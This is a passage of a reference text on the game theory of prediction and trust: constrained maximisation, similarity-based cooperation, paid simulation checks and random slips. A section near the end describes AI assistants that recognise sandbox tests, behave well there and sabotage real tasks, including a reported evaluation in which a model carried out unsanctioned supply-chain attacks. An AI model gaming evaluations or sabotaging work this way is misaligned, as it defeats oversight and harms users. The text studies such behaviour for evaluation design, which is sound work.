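Each player does best by choosing the same disposition as the other. Constraint is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is more than 20% likely to choose it. Below 20%, straightforward maximisation is better. Two rational players who each expect the other to choose straightforward maximisation will therefore both choose it, and both expectations will be correct. Franssen concludes that both would choose constraint only under "very demanding assumptions".

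Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each player is willing to cooperate if assured that the other will. According to Uzan-Milofsky, Gauthier came to think in the 1990s that the prisoner's dilemma was the wrong starting point and that a theory of rational cooperation had to solve an assurance game. That is a real concession, but an assurance game is still easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, since neither player wants to exploit a partner who has chosen constraint.

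Correlation between the players' choices would also help. Haji (1989), in *The "inescapable" prisoner's dilemma*, considers two prisoners who are 99% likely to choose the same disposition, with payoffs of 10, 9, 1 and 0. Choosing constraint is then worth 8.91 and choosing straightforward maximisation 1.09. But these are evidential expected values, and Lewis's objection to cooperating with a replica applies to them too. Sobel, in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, examines two arguments that Gauthier contrasted. Gauthier rejected the first, in which straightforward maximisation wins because a person's disposition doesn't affect the probability that others cooperate. He accepted the second, in which that probability depends on the disposition. His case therefore requires other people to respond to the disposition they see, which discrimination measures.

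Even a disposition that other people can see may not last. Macintosh (1991) raises a problem like the rescued hitchhiker's in *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma*. By Gauthier's standard, an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that benefits the agent, but once one player has acted, the other does better by switching to a disposition to defect.

Macintosh's solution is that people facing a prisoner's dilemma would have reason to adopt new preferences, under which cooperating with similar people is the best choice. This removes the temptation to switch, if people can change their preferences at will and others can tell when they have.

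### Danielson's rule

Macintosh agrees with Danielson that it pays to exploit people who would cooperate with anyone, as reciprocal cooperators do and constrained maximisers do not.

Danielson's rule may also make cooperation more stable. Suppose that recognition is perfect and the population contains only constrained maximisers and unconditional cooperators. Everyone earns R, so unconditional cooperators can become more common by chance. A straightforward maximiser who joins this population earns T from each unconditional cooperator and P from each constrained maximiser. It does better than the constrained maximisers once unconditional cooperators make up more than (R − P)/(T − P) of the population, which is half for both sets of payoffs in the earlier table. This cannot happen among reciprocal cooperators, because unconditional cooperators earn only S from them and die out (own calculation).

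One reply is that Gauthier's theory was meant to show that rational people have reason to behave morally, so a rule that requires them to exploit the most trusting people they meet defeats its purpose.

Danielson's rule also requires a harder prediction, because the predictor must forecast how the other player would respond to defection as well as to cooperation. If a partner who is not an unconditional cooperator would notice an attempt at exploitation and defect, exploiting pays only when the probability that the partner is unconditional exceeds (R − P)/(T − P), which is again half. Two reciprocal cooperators who mistake each other for unconditional ones will both defect (own calculation).

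### Predicting a prediction

Two conditional cooperators can also predict each other perfectly and still never cooperate, a problem that better accuracy does not solve. If both predict cooperation, both cooperate, and if both predict defection, both defect. The predictions are correct in either case.

Macintosh credits Richmond Campbell with naming a related difficulty the "circularity problem". If each player is disposed to cooperate only if the other is so disposed, neither is yet disposed to cooperate, and nothing starts the cooperation. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* adds that both players must not only be good at detecting dispositions but also know how good the other is, know that the other knows this, and so on. A constrained maximiser who doubts that a partner can recognise constrained maximisers has reason to expect defection, even from someone with the same disposition.

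The players can break the circle by responding to something other than a prediction of each other's act. In the simplest solution, two people send computer programs to play for them, and each program can read the other's code. A program that cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects, will cooperate with an exact copy without predicting anything. But a difference of one character makes it defect, and real agents can rarely inspect each other so completely.

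### Cooperating with similar agents

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) replaces the code with a single number, given to each agent, that measures how different their policies are. A mediator might supply this number, or the agents might have rough evidence of their similarity, such as having come from the same code base. The number compares the agents' policies and changes if one agent adopts a different policy, whereas Fischer's similarity threshold concerned how likely two players are to choose alike.

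In the simplest example, each player gives an agent a cut-off. Each agent sees the distance between the two cut-offs plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent, and cooperates if this number is no higher than its own cut-off. The payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0, which is a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, with 1 added to every payoff.

Suppose one player chooses a cut-off of ½ and the other ¾. The distance is ¼, so the first agent cooperates if its noise is at most ¼, and the second if its noise is at most ½. They therefore cooperate 25% and 50% of the time, and the players average 2.25 and 1.25. The first player would have done better by also choosing ¾, because both agents would then have cooperated 75% of the time and both players would have averaged 2.5 (own calculations).

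If both players choose 1, both agents always cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player lowers their cut-off to 0.9, their agent cooperates only 80% of the time, because it is stricter and also sees a larger difference. The other agent sees the larger difference too, but its cut-off is still 1, so it cooperates 90% of the time. The first player gains 0.2 from cooperating less and loses 0.3 because the other agent cooperates less. Setting a higher cut-off than the other player's does not help either, because it only makes the other agent less cooperative.

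For every two percentage points by which a player's agent reduces its cooperation, the partner's agent reduces its own by one. This is equivalent to a discrimination of 0.5, so the usual condition for cooperation in a donation game is that b must be at least twice c (own derivation). When this condition holds, any two equal cut-offs between 0 and 1 are in equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing theirs alone. Two cut-offs of 0.3, for instance, are in equilibrium even though the agents cooperate only 30% of the time. Any two cut-offs of 0 or less, with which the agents always defect, are also in equilibrium.

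### What noise does

In this example, the amount of noise doesn't affect how hard it is to cooperate. If the noise is ten times larger, the players can choose cut-offs ten times higher and get the same results.

The shape of the noise matters. If it has no upper limit, as with a bell curve, no cut-off is high enough to guarantee cooperation, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that full cooperation is impossible in equilibrium. When b is twice c, the shared cut-off cannot be higher than the most common value of the noise, so with a bell curve the agents can cooperate at most half the time. When b is three times c, they can cooperate up to about 96% of the time (own calculation), so a larger benefit restores most of the lost cooperation.

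Deception is a more serious obstacle. Oesterheld and colleagues also consider players who try, sometimes successfully, to make the difference look like zero. Suppose everyone else always cooperates with agents that seem similar, and a defector can fake a perfect match with probability 1 − d. Others then cooperate with the defector with probability 1 − d and always cooperate with an honest copy, so discrimination is d. Full cooperation can survive only if d is at least c/b. If b is three times c, the fake must fail at least a third of the time (own derivation).

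A label that anyone can copy gives cooperators no protection. Biologists and social scientists have simulated populations in which individuals carry visible tags and can choose to cooperate only with those who share their tag. A defector can carry the same tag as a cooperator, so in a game between two players the only equilibrium is for both to defect. Some simulated populations still maintain some cooperation. A group with a new tag happens to be cooperative and grows. Defectors with the same tag then take it over, but meanwhile another cooperative group has appeared.

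### Can agents learn it?

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether neural networks could find these equilibria in a more complicated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating meant reproducing one function with ten inputs and three outputs, defecting meant reproducing another, and a network could also do something in between. Each network got −1 if both cooperated and −5 if both defected. Each received a noisy measure of how differently the two behaved, and the networks took turns adjusting to do better against each other.

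Networks that started from random settings almost always learned to defect. In all 26 runs, at least one player ended below −5, and the average was −5.26. They had the same problem as the first few constrained maximisers in a population of defectors. Cooperating with similar agents is the best response to a partner that does the same, but a randomly chosen network is very unlikely to use the similarity measure in the right way, and the best response to a partner that ignores similarity is to defect.

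The researchers then pretrained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random networks. This taught the networks to cooperate when the measured difference was small and to defect more as it grew. When these networks then trained against each other, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77, about 56% of the way from mutual defection to mutual cooperation (own calculation). The two players' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average. The networks had cooperated almost fully at the end of pretraining, but they cooperated much less once each was training to find its own best response.

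Another method, LOLA, lets each network account for how its own changes will affect what the other learns. It sometimes led to cooperation without a head start, but much less reliably. Of 128 combinations of settings, only six produced partial cooperation in at least three of five runs, and the best of these then succeeded in 12 of 20 further runs.

These results show that similarity-based cooperation can survive while both sides try to improve their own payoffs, at least between small networks with a reliable measure of similarity. It is less clear whether cooperation would survive against a capable exploiter. The head start teaches a network to distinguish copies of itself from random networks, and an opponent trained to exploit it would be neither. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that their networks may therefore cooperate with opponents too different from themselves.

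## When prediction is costly and the other party can randomise

So far, the predictor has obtained its forecasts without spending money or effort. Real trustors often have to spend one or the other to find out what a trustee will do, and they may prefer to trust blindly, which gives the trustee a chance to exploit that trust. The trustee may also deliberately randomise, so that even a perfect investigation reveals only the probability of betrayal.

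### A perfect check at a price

Kovařík and colleagues study paid prediction using their example of the company whose AI assistant offers to manage Alice's savings. If she trusts the assistant and it is honest, she and the company each gain $25,000. If it betrays her, she loses $100,000 and the company gains $150,000. The company now shares some of the assistant's source code. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to run the assistant in a sandbox, which it cannot distinguish from real use, and see exactly what it will do. She can decline the offer, trust the assistant without checking, or pay for the check and trust the assistant only if it passes.

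If Alice always checked and the company was always honest, she would get 18 and the company 25. But this would not last, because Alice would save the 7 spent on checking and trust blindly, and the company would then earn more by betraying her. If the company always betrayed, she would decline without checking. So the betrayal rate must be strictly between zero and one. The checking rate must be too, because the company would be honest if Alice always checked, making the check a waste of money, and would betray her if she trusted it without ever checking.

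In the cooperative equilibrium, each side randomises at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing. Skipping the check saves Alice 7 but loses her 100 whenever the company betrays her, so she is indifferent between checking and not checking when the company betrays 7% of the time. Honesty earns the company a guaranteed 25. Betrayal earns it 150, but only if Alice skips the check, so the company is indifferent when she skips it one time in six. Alice then averages 16.25 and the company 25. The company gets away with a betrayal in only about 1.2% of cases (own calculation).

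When checking is cheaper, the company betrays less often, but Alice checks just as often. At a price of 2, the company betrays 2% of the time and Alice still checks five times in six, because her rate depends only on the company's payoffs. The company averages 25 at any price below 20, so within that range it has no financial reason to make its assistant easier to inspect. Above 20, the check is never worth buying (own calculation).

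A cheap check does not guarantee cooperation either. If Alice thinks the assistant is less than 28% likely to be honest, even a perfect check is worth less than 7 to her, so she declines (own calculation). A company that expects her to decline loses nothing by programming the assistant to steal, so mutual distrust is also an equilibrium.

### A check that makes mistakes

Suppose an honest assistant passes the check with probability h and a dishonest one with probability f. (The derivation that follows is this reference's own.) If Alice checks every time, the company earns an average of 25h from an honest assistant and 150f from a dishonest one. She can therefore deter betrayal only if h/f is at least 6. This is the trustee's threshold from the ordinary trust game, and charging for the forecast does not change it.

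The check must also be worth its price to Alice. It is worth most to her when the assistant is honest 80% of the time, because trusting and declining then both yield an average of 0. Following the check yields 0.8 × 25h − 0.2 × 100f, or 20(h − f). To cover a price of 7, discrimination J = h − f must therefore be at least 7/20, or 0.35.

If the check meets both conditions, the equilibrium rates are:

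Checking: 5 / (5 + h − 6f)

Betrayal: [7 + 25(1 − h)] / [100(1 − f) + 25(1 − h)]

| Quality of the check | Alice checks | Company betrays | Alice's average | Company's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 83.3% | 7.0% | 16.25 | 25.00 |
| Right 95% of the time, both ways | 88.5% | 8.6% | 14.29 | 23.89 |
| Right 90% of the time, both ways | 94.3% | 10.3% | 12.16 | 22.64 |
| Right 85.7% of the time, both ways | 100% | 11.8% | 10.20 | 21.43 |
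| h = 0.62, f = 0.02 | 90.9% | 15.3% | 5.81 | 16.36 |
| h = 0.90, f = 0.30 | never | no cooperation | 0 | 0 |

Errors make Alice check more often, because each check deters less. A higher price for checking does not have this effect. Errors also increase betrayal. When a check turns away honest assistants, Alice loses good deals as well as the fee, so she tolerates more dishonesty before she checks.

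With equal error rates, the ratio of 6 requires an accuracy of 85.7%. Discrimination is then 0.71, so the price matters only if it exceeds about 14.3. The price matters more for very strict checks. A check with h = 0.30 and f = 0.01 has a ratio of 30, which would easily keep the company honest, but its discrimination is only 0.29. Alice would not pay 7 for it because it rejects too many honest assistants.

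Bagwell, in *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995), showed that even slight noise in observing the first mover's choice eliminates the advantage of moving first. In Alice's game, for example, if she were certain that the company was honest, she would blame a failed check on noise and trust the assistant anyway, so the company could betray her safely. Morgan and Várdy, in *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013), found a similar result when observation has a small cost, although the advantage returns if the players are not fully rational.

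Cooperation survives in the table because the company betrays often enough for Alice to act on a failed check. When the check is right 90% of the time, an assistant that fails it has only a 49% chance of being honest, below the 80% she needs (own calculation). Pelosse's *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (2024) finds a comparable equilibrium in contests where the second mover can buy a signal of the first mover's action and choose its precision. Randomising preserves the full value of commitment in those contests. In Solan and Yariv's *Games with Espionage* (1998), players can buy noisy information about each other's plans. In its version of a game about a chain store facing new competitors, cheap espionage leads some established firms to fight and others to give way.

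A check that sometimes gives no answer can be much more useful than one that gives wrong answers. Suppose that for 7 Alice either learns what the assistant will do or learns nothing. Some cooperation is possible if she gets an answer more than 35% of the time. If she gets one at least 83.3% of the time, she can trust the assistant whenever the check gives no answer, and the company betrays in at most 8.4% of cases. Just below 83.3%, she must sometimes decline when she gets no answer, and the betrayal rate jumps to 20% (own calculations). In *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information*, Young and Belmonte (2020) found transitions at critical probabilities in "oracle games", where a player can pay more for a better chance of learning the opponent's move.

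### When the trustee randomises on purpose

The 2023 model assumes that the simulation predicts even the outcome of the assistant's random choices. The sequel, *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, allows the assistant to have a source of randomness that nobody else can predict, so a simulation reveals only how likely the assistant is to take each action. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an opponent gains nothing by learning that the assistant plays each move a third of the time.

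The difference is large in the game where Bob's robot asks Alice for a loan. Honesty earns each side 20, betrayal moves 100 from Alice to Bob, and a check costs Alice 2. If a check revealed exactly what the robot would do, Bob would betray 2% of the time and Alice would check 80% of the time. Alice would average 17.6 and Bob 20 (own calculation).

If the check reveals only probabilities, cooperation collapses. Suppose Bob plans to send a robot that is always honest. He could replace it with one that is honest 99% of the time, and Alice would still trust it after checking because the deal is still very good for her. Bob can keep lowering the robot's honesty. At 85%, Alice's average gain from trusting it equals the 2 she paid for the check. She will still trust a robot below that level, down to her threshold of 83.3% in this game, because she can't recover the 2 by refusing. A robot at that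 threshold earns Bob an average of 33.3 when she trusts it, compared with 20 for a fully honest one (own calculation).

At 83.3%, however, Alice gains nothing on average by trusting the robot, so checking leaves her 2 worse off. She therefore never checks, which means Bob has no reason to send even an 83.3% honest robot, and she declines the loan. Alice could have learned the robot's exact probabilities by checking, but Bob would have chosen ones that left her no profit.

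Alice can't refuse a deal that is still slightly good for her. Suppose she could bind herself to reject any robot that she finds to be less than 95% honest. Bob would then usually send a 95% honest robot, but 2% of the time he would send one that always betrays. Alice would average 11.7 and Bob 24 (own calculation). But she would have to reject a robot she found to be 94% honest, even though trusting it would gain her 12.8 on average. Alice therefore needs a commitment to refuse after a forecast that is only just favourable, whereas the predictor in the prisoner's dilemma needed one to cooperate after a favourable forecast.

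### Trusting less than fully

In the sequel, Alice can also restore cooperation if she has a safer way to trust Bob. She might secretly register her business somewhere with higher taxes but more secure banks. Honest dealing would then earn each side only 10, but betrayal would cost her only 25 and earn Bob 25.

| Alice's payoff, Bob's payoff | Robot is honest | Robot betrays |
|---|---|---|
| **Full trust** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
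| **Partial trust** | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| **Decline** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Bob can again make his robot a little dishonest, but less so than before. If q is the probability that the robot is honest, Alice prefers full trust to partial trust when 20q − 100(1 − q) exceeds 10q − 25(1 − q), which simplifies to q > 75/85, or about 88.2%. (The paper gives this as 75/10, or 88.3%, apparently by mistake.) If Bob set q lower, Alice would switch to partial trust and he would earn less. At 88.2%, full trust is worth an average of 5.9 to Alice, which is enough to pay for a check.

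In the new equilibrium, Bob usually sends the robot that is honest 88.2% of the time, but occasionally sends one that always betrays. Alice sometimes checks which robot he sent, then fully trusts the mostly honest one and refuses the treacherous one. When she doesn't check, she trusts partially. If each check lowers her payoff by 2, Bob sends the treacherous robot 8% of the time and Alice checks about 31% of the time. Alice's average payoff is then 3.4 and Bob's is 17.2. This equilibrium holds as long as a check lowers her payoff by no more than about 4.8 (own calculations).

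Partial trust has to offer a better ratio of gain to risk than full trust. Here Alice stands to gain 10 by risking 25 with partial trust, compared with 20 by risking 100 with full trust. An option that halved both the gain and the risk of full trust would not help, because she could get the same average by tossing a coin to choose between full trust and declining. The sequel proves that checking makes both sides better off in a broad class of games with such degrees of trust, provided that the check costs little and the trustee benefits enough from being fully trusted and honouring that trust.

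The robot also must not know how much Alice is trusting it. If it did, Bob could program it to betray partial trust every time, leaving her with the original choice between full trust and none. A more general theorem in the sequel covers every game in which the trustee sees the trustor's move before acting and never responds in a way that both could improve on. In these games, paying to learn the trustee's probabilities does not create an equilibrium that is better for both, because the trustee can make the alternatives so unattractive that the trustor accepts barely more than she could have guaranteed herself.

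### Where checking helps and where it hurts

The 2023 paper has a more encouraging theorem for checks that reveal the exact action. It applies when only a lack of trust in the trustee prevents cooperation, meaning that both players would do better than in any existing equilibrium if the trustee could visibly commit to one action. Apart from some cases involving ties, adding a check to such a game creates an equilibrium that is better for both players if the check's cost is low enough.

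In other games, even a free check can hurt the player who makes it. Suppose Row chooses up or down and Column chooses left or right:

| Row's payoff, Column's payoff | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If Row doesn't check Column's choice, left is better for Column whatever Row does, so Row chooses down and gets 2. If Column expects Row to check first, Column does better by choosing right, because Row will respond with up. Column then gets 2 instead of 1, and Row gets 1 instead of 2.

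Checking can also hurt both players when one of them has something to hide. Kovařík and colleagues describe two partners who could earn 100 each from a start-up. The first partner would then lock the profits behind a four-letter password. With 456,976 possible passwords, the second partner would not risk jail by guessing. But if the second partner could simulate the choice of password, they would steal the money, and the first partner would foresee this and refuse to start the business. A check that reveals only probabilities does not cause this problem, because the first partner can generate the password at random. The sequel uses this example to show that such a check sometimes helps both players when a check that predicts exact actions does not.

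The sequel also finds that learning probabilities can help two players who need to coordinate as well as trust each other, for instance when they can do business in two ways and each prefers a different one. But deciding whether checking would help is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently for every large game.

### Trustees that know about the check

All these results assume that the trustee cannot tell a simulation from reality. If Alice's assistant could always tell, it would behave honestly in the sandbox and steal her money afterwards. Suppose it sometimes recognises the sandbox, and the check is otherwise perfect. An honest assistant always passes, so h is 1. A dishonest one passes whenever it recognises the sandbox, so f is the probability of recognition. The ratio h/f is therefore at least 6 only if a dishonest assistant recognises the sandbox no more than one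 time in six (own derivation).

AI systems may already do better than that. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) tested whether OpenAI's model would attack software suppliers without permission in simulated environments. The model often reasoned about whether its surroundings were simulated and correctly pointed out flaws in them. It still attacked frequently, even when it expressed substantial uncertainty about whether the targets were real, and it often changed its verdict on a particular target within a single run. Suspecting a test can therefore cause errors in either direction. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test raises the false-alarm rate, while one that misbehaves only because it thinks nothing is real looks less trustworthy than it is, which lowers the hit rate. The researchers warn, however, that GPT-6 Astra may have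 been using the simulation as an excuse.

If a trustee cannot recognise tests, repeated testing can restrain it even if it acts at random. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) imagine a coding assistant that wants to plant security holes and gets nothing from honest work. Its developer runs 1,000 tests and releases it for 10,000 tasks only if it passes them all. The assistant can't tell tests from real tasks, so it has to choose one rate of sabotage for both. Its best rate is about 1 in 1,000, which gives it a 37% chance of passing and, if it passes, lets it sabotage only about ten of the 10,000 tasks.

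A trustee who gains from honest dealing is easier to keep honest. Suppose Alice commits to running Bob's robot several times and refusing the loan if it betrays her even once. By the same formula, Bob's best robot is honest 62.5% of the time if she runs it once, 83.3% if she runs it twice and 93.8% if she runs it three times. With four or more runs, Bob does best with a completely honest robot (own calculation). Alice learns much less from four runs than she would from the robot's exact probabilities, but under her strict rule any dishonesty lowers Bob's chance of getting the loan.

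More tests do not always help if the assistant can sometimes tell whether it is being tested. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues consider an assistant that occasionally sees an unmistakable sign of whether it is in a test. If real tasks often contain signs that they are real, the assistant can pass any number of tests by behaving perfectly whenever it is unsure and sabotaging only the tasks it knows are real. If the signs appear mainly in tests, their absence suggests that a task is real, so the assistant may attempt sabotage while still unsure, and a test can catch it. A subtler saboteur might also limit itself to harm that the evaluators would not notice.

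*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) extends the model to tests that cover several kinds of situation, such as tests of a self-driving car in the city, on the motorway and in bad weather. A badly motivated system may then always behave well in one kind of situation to preserve its chance of misbehaving in another, so good conduct in the city would be weak evidence of good conduct on the motorway.

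Two agents that might both be simulations can have a reason to cooperate with each other. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), both players watch a simulation of their own game before they act. The simulated players may have watched a simulation too, and so on. A player who defects may therefore be simulated, in which case the other real player will see the defection and the defector's real counterpart will suffer. The paper proves that this setup is equivalent to a repeated game in which the probability of another round is the probability of a further simulation. With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, players who defect forever after seeing any defection can sustain full cooperation if that probability is at least one half (own calculation).

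## What random human behaviour does to each threshold

A company may have its assistant act at random because that earns more, but people are often unpredictable without meaning to be. They may choose more or less at random, have reasons the predictor doesn't know about, or change their minds after the forecast. Although random slips make it easier to give people a reason to cooperate, they also make it harder to give anyone a reason to trust them.

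### The limit on accuracy

Suppose Ann cooperates with probability 0.7, given everything a predictor could know about her in advance. A predictor that always forecasts cooperation is right 70% of the time. No predictor of her individual choices can do better, because each forecast of defection has only a 30% chance of being right. If half of a group are like Ann and the other half cooperate with probability 0.95, the highest possible accuracy for the whole group is 82.5%.

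The predictor has no information that distinguishes the occasions when Ann cooperates from those when she defects, so J is zero for her individual acts. But if she started cooperating only 20% of the time, a good predictor could notice and forecast defection. She can still gain from a cooperative disposition, even though nobody can predict her individual acts. A 70% chance of cooperation is also enough for some trustors. Kreps's trustor needs only 33.3%, but Alice, who risks $100,000 on Bob's robot to gain $20,000, needs 83.3%.

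Some people seem to choose partly by chance. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen (2023), in *Stable Randomisation*, gave people 20 copies of the same choice at once, so they could learn nothing between copies. A sizeable share varied their answers in every type of task, even when one option was plainly better. Romero and Rosokha (2023), in *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that most of their subjects used strategies with an element of chance.

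Behaviour that looks random may still contain patterns. In *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues paid people to write strings of eight imaginary coin flips that a computer could not distinguish from real ones. People tend to expect a run of heads to end in tails, so their first seven flips help predict the eighth. The best theory tested captured only 24% of the possible improvement over blind guessing.

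Fudenberg and colleagues also measured the limit on predicting how people play unfamiliar games with three possible actions. For each game, they forecast the action that other participants had chosen most often, which is the best possible forecast for someone who knows only the payoffs. It was wrong 41% of the time in games where no action was always worse than another, and 27% of the time in games where one action was by far the best reply to an opponent choosing at random.

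Those error rates do not show how random each person's choices are, because the rule made the same forecast for everybody. If two people always chose differently from each other, their choices would look random under this rule even if each person were perfectly predictable. Once a model is close to the best accuracy its information allows, *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) advises researchers to measure new variables instead of refining the formula. A predictor can raise this kind of ceiling by learning more about each person, but it cannot raise the one for Ann.

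A person may also change their mind between the forecast and the act. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, insists that players in Newcomb's problem have ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, and may reach a different conclusion. Neal thinks a predictor could use ordinary statistical patterns to be accurate enough for evidential decision theory to recommend taking one box. But near-perfect accuracy would require simulating the player's thoughts, including any second thoughts.

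Evidence on how quickly people change is mixed. *Variability in repeated economic games* reports that people's behaviour in a trust game was not stable over ten sessions in 20 days. *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, which studied more than 7,000 people in four countries, found cooperation stable over time and across settings. The two findings may be compatible, because a population can keep much the same ranking from most to least cooperative while individuals vary from day to day.

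Cooperators may also be more likely than defectors to change strategy. In the experiment in *The stability of conditional cooperation*, 27 of the 35 people who began as unconditional defectors mostly kept to that strategy in the last five rounds. Of the 54 who began by exactly matching others' cooperation, only 16 mostly kept doing so. The participants played repeatedly and could learn from their partners, so these figures don't measure how often someone would change strategy after a single forecast.

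### People who slip

Game theorists call an accidental departure from one's intended act a tremble. Experimenters can create trembles deliberately, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Its the thought that counts*, where the players' intended actions were carried out with error. Suppose a predictor reads people's dispositions with discrimination J, and each person then does the opposite of what they are disposed to do with probability ε, whatever the forecast was. (The derivations in this part are the reference's own.) In the donation game, with h and f now describing forecasts about dispositions, the average payoffs are:

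Cooperative disposition: hb − (1 − ε)c

Defecting disposition: fb − εc

A cooperative disposition therefore pays when

J > (1 − 2ε)c/b.

Random slips lower the incentive threshold. A cooperative person sometimes fails to cooperate and a defector sometimes cooperates by accident, so a cooperative disposition adds less to a person's expected cost. The benefit doesn't change, because the predictor responds to the disposition. If the benefit is twice the cost and people slip 10% of the time, J must exceed 0.4 instead of 0.5. In a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, the same slip rate lowers the required accuracy from 71.4% to 67.1%.

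This advantage disappears if the predictor slips equally often when it acts on its forecast. Being read as cooperative then raises the chance of receiving b by only (1 − 2ε)J. Both sides of the inequality shrink by the same factor, so the threshold is again c/b.

If slips are more common in one direction, the factor 1 − 2ε becomes 1 minus the sum of the two slip rates. For example, when 20% of cooperative people defect and no defectors cooperate, J must exceed 0.8c/b.

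Trembles also make a predictor look worse than it is. If the two dispositions are equally common, its discrimination between *acts* falls to (1 − 2ε)J. The drop is larger if one disposition is rare. Suppose 900 people in 1,000 are cooperative and everyone slips 10% of the time. Then 90 cooperative people defect by accident and 90 defectors defect on purpose, so discrimination between acts falls to about 49% of J.

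Two predictors that forecast acts equally accurately can therefore support very different amounts of cooperation. Suppose both are 80% accurate in a population where half the people are cooperative. The first identifies every disposition correctly, but people act against their dispositions 20% of the time. The second misidentifies 20% of dispositions, but people always act on their dispositions. With the first predictor, J is 1 and the threshold is 0.6c/b, so a cooperative disposition pays in any donation game. With the second, J is 0.6 and the threshold is c/b, so a cooperative disposition pays only if b is more than 1.67 times c.

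A trustor can't ignore the slips, because even after reading a disposition perfectly, she can be at most 1 − ε sure that the trustee will honour her trust. If trustees like Bob slip 20% of the time, Alice can be at most 80% sure, which is below the 83.3% she needs. She would therefore lose money on average even if she lent only to people she had correctly identified as honest.

The trustee's threshold in the same game falls. An honest trustee who slips gets 100 instead of 20 (in thousands of dollars), and a dishonest one who slips gets 20 instead of 100, so an honest disposition pays when

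h/f > [(1 − ε)T + εR] / [(1 − ε)R + εT].

The table shows how accurately a predictor must read dispositions, assuming equal error rates. The last column also assumes that half of all trustees are honest.

| Tremble rate ε | Cooperating pays in a donation game with b = 2c | Honouring trust pays Bob | Trusting pays Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 5% | 72.5% | 80% | 87.0% |
| 10% | 70% | 76.7% | 91.7% |
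| 15% | 67.5% | 73.3% | 97.6% |
| 20% | 65% | 70% | never |

Bob's lower threshold doesn't help him if Alice refuses every loan. Above a tremble rate of 16.7%, she will lend only on better terms, however accurate the prediction is. Under the partial trust described earlier, she gains 10 or loses 25, so an 80% chance of honesty gives her an average gain of 3.

### Choosing the better option more often

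Trembles are equally likely whether a mistake costs a cent or a fortune. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, proposed a model in which costly mistakes are rarer. People choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always, and they expect others to do the same. In the usual version, the probability of cooperating is

1 / (1 + e^(−λx)),

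where x is the average gain from cooperating instead of defecting, and λ measures how precisely a person responds to payoffs. If λ is zero, people choose at random. If it is very large, they almost always take the better option. When x is zero, the probability is 50% whatever the value of λ.

In a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, where people know how accurate the predictor is, they gain 2J − 1 by cooperating. The incentive threshold is therefore an accuracy of 75% (own calculations).

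| Predictor's accuracy | Gain from cooperating | Share who cooperate, λ = 2 | Share who cooperate, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1 | 11.9% | under 0.1% |
| 62.5% | −0.5 | 26.9% | 0.7% |
| 75% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 87.5% | 0.5 | 73.1% | 99.3% |
| 100% | 1 | 88.1% | over 99.9% |

Increasing accuracy from 70% to 80% would make perfectly rational people switch from defecting to cooperating. With λ = 2, the same increase raises cooperation only from 40% to 60%. People are also hardest to predict near the threshold, where the two options are almost equally good.

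A trustor may therefore need the trustee to have much more than a slight incentive to be honest. Honesty is the better choice for Bob if the penalty for betrayal is above 80. But if λ is 0.1 per thousand dollars, a penalty of 81 makes him honest only 52.5% of the time. If Alice has no other evidence about him, the penalty must be at least 96.1 to raise that to the 83.3% she needs (own calculation).

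In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with no predictor, defection is always better, so the model never predicts a cooperation rate above 50%. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, calculate a rate of roughly 15% for payoffs of 12, 7, 4 and 0 when λ is 0.4. Capraro and Halpern object that people sometimes cooperate far more than the model predicts, citing an experiment with nearly 80% cooperation when b was ten times c.

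The objection is correct for players who think their choice is unrelated to the other player's. But the objectors also suggest that people feel they may be giving themselves away, and this idea can be combined with quantal response. If b is 10, c is 1 and λ is 2, the combined model gives 80% cooperation among people who believe J is only about 0.17 (own calculation). The two ideas together could therefore account for the result, though this calculation doesn't show that they do.

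To turn a threshold into a rate of cooperation, one also has to estimate λ, and Goeree and colleagues warn that a value that fits one experiment may not fit another. *A Model of Human Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Capraro, 2013) calls such models descriptive rather than predictive for this reason. Capraro doubts that payoffs alone can predict what an individual will do, but thinks they can predict a population's average.

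Cooperation doesn't always rise with the gain from it, either. Many experiments have found that people contribute more to a common pool when contributions are worth more, but *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* found no such rise when people played only once.

Few people switch exactly at the threshold, as a perfectly rational player would. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a computer that cooperated until they first defected and then defected for the rest of the game. The players knew this rule, so they didn't have to guess how the computer would respond, but only 3–8% of them made the rational choice at least 95% of the time.

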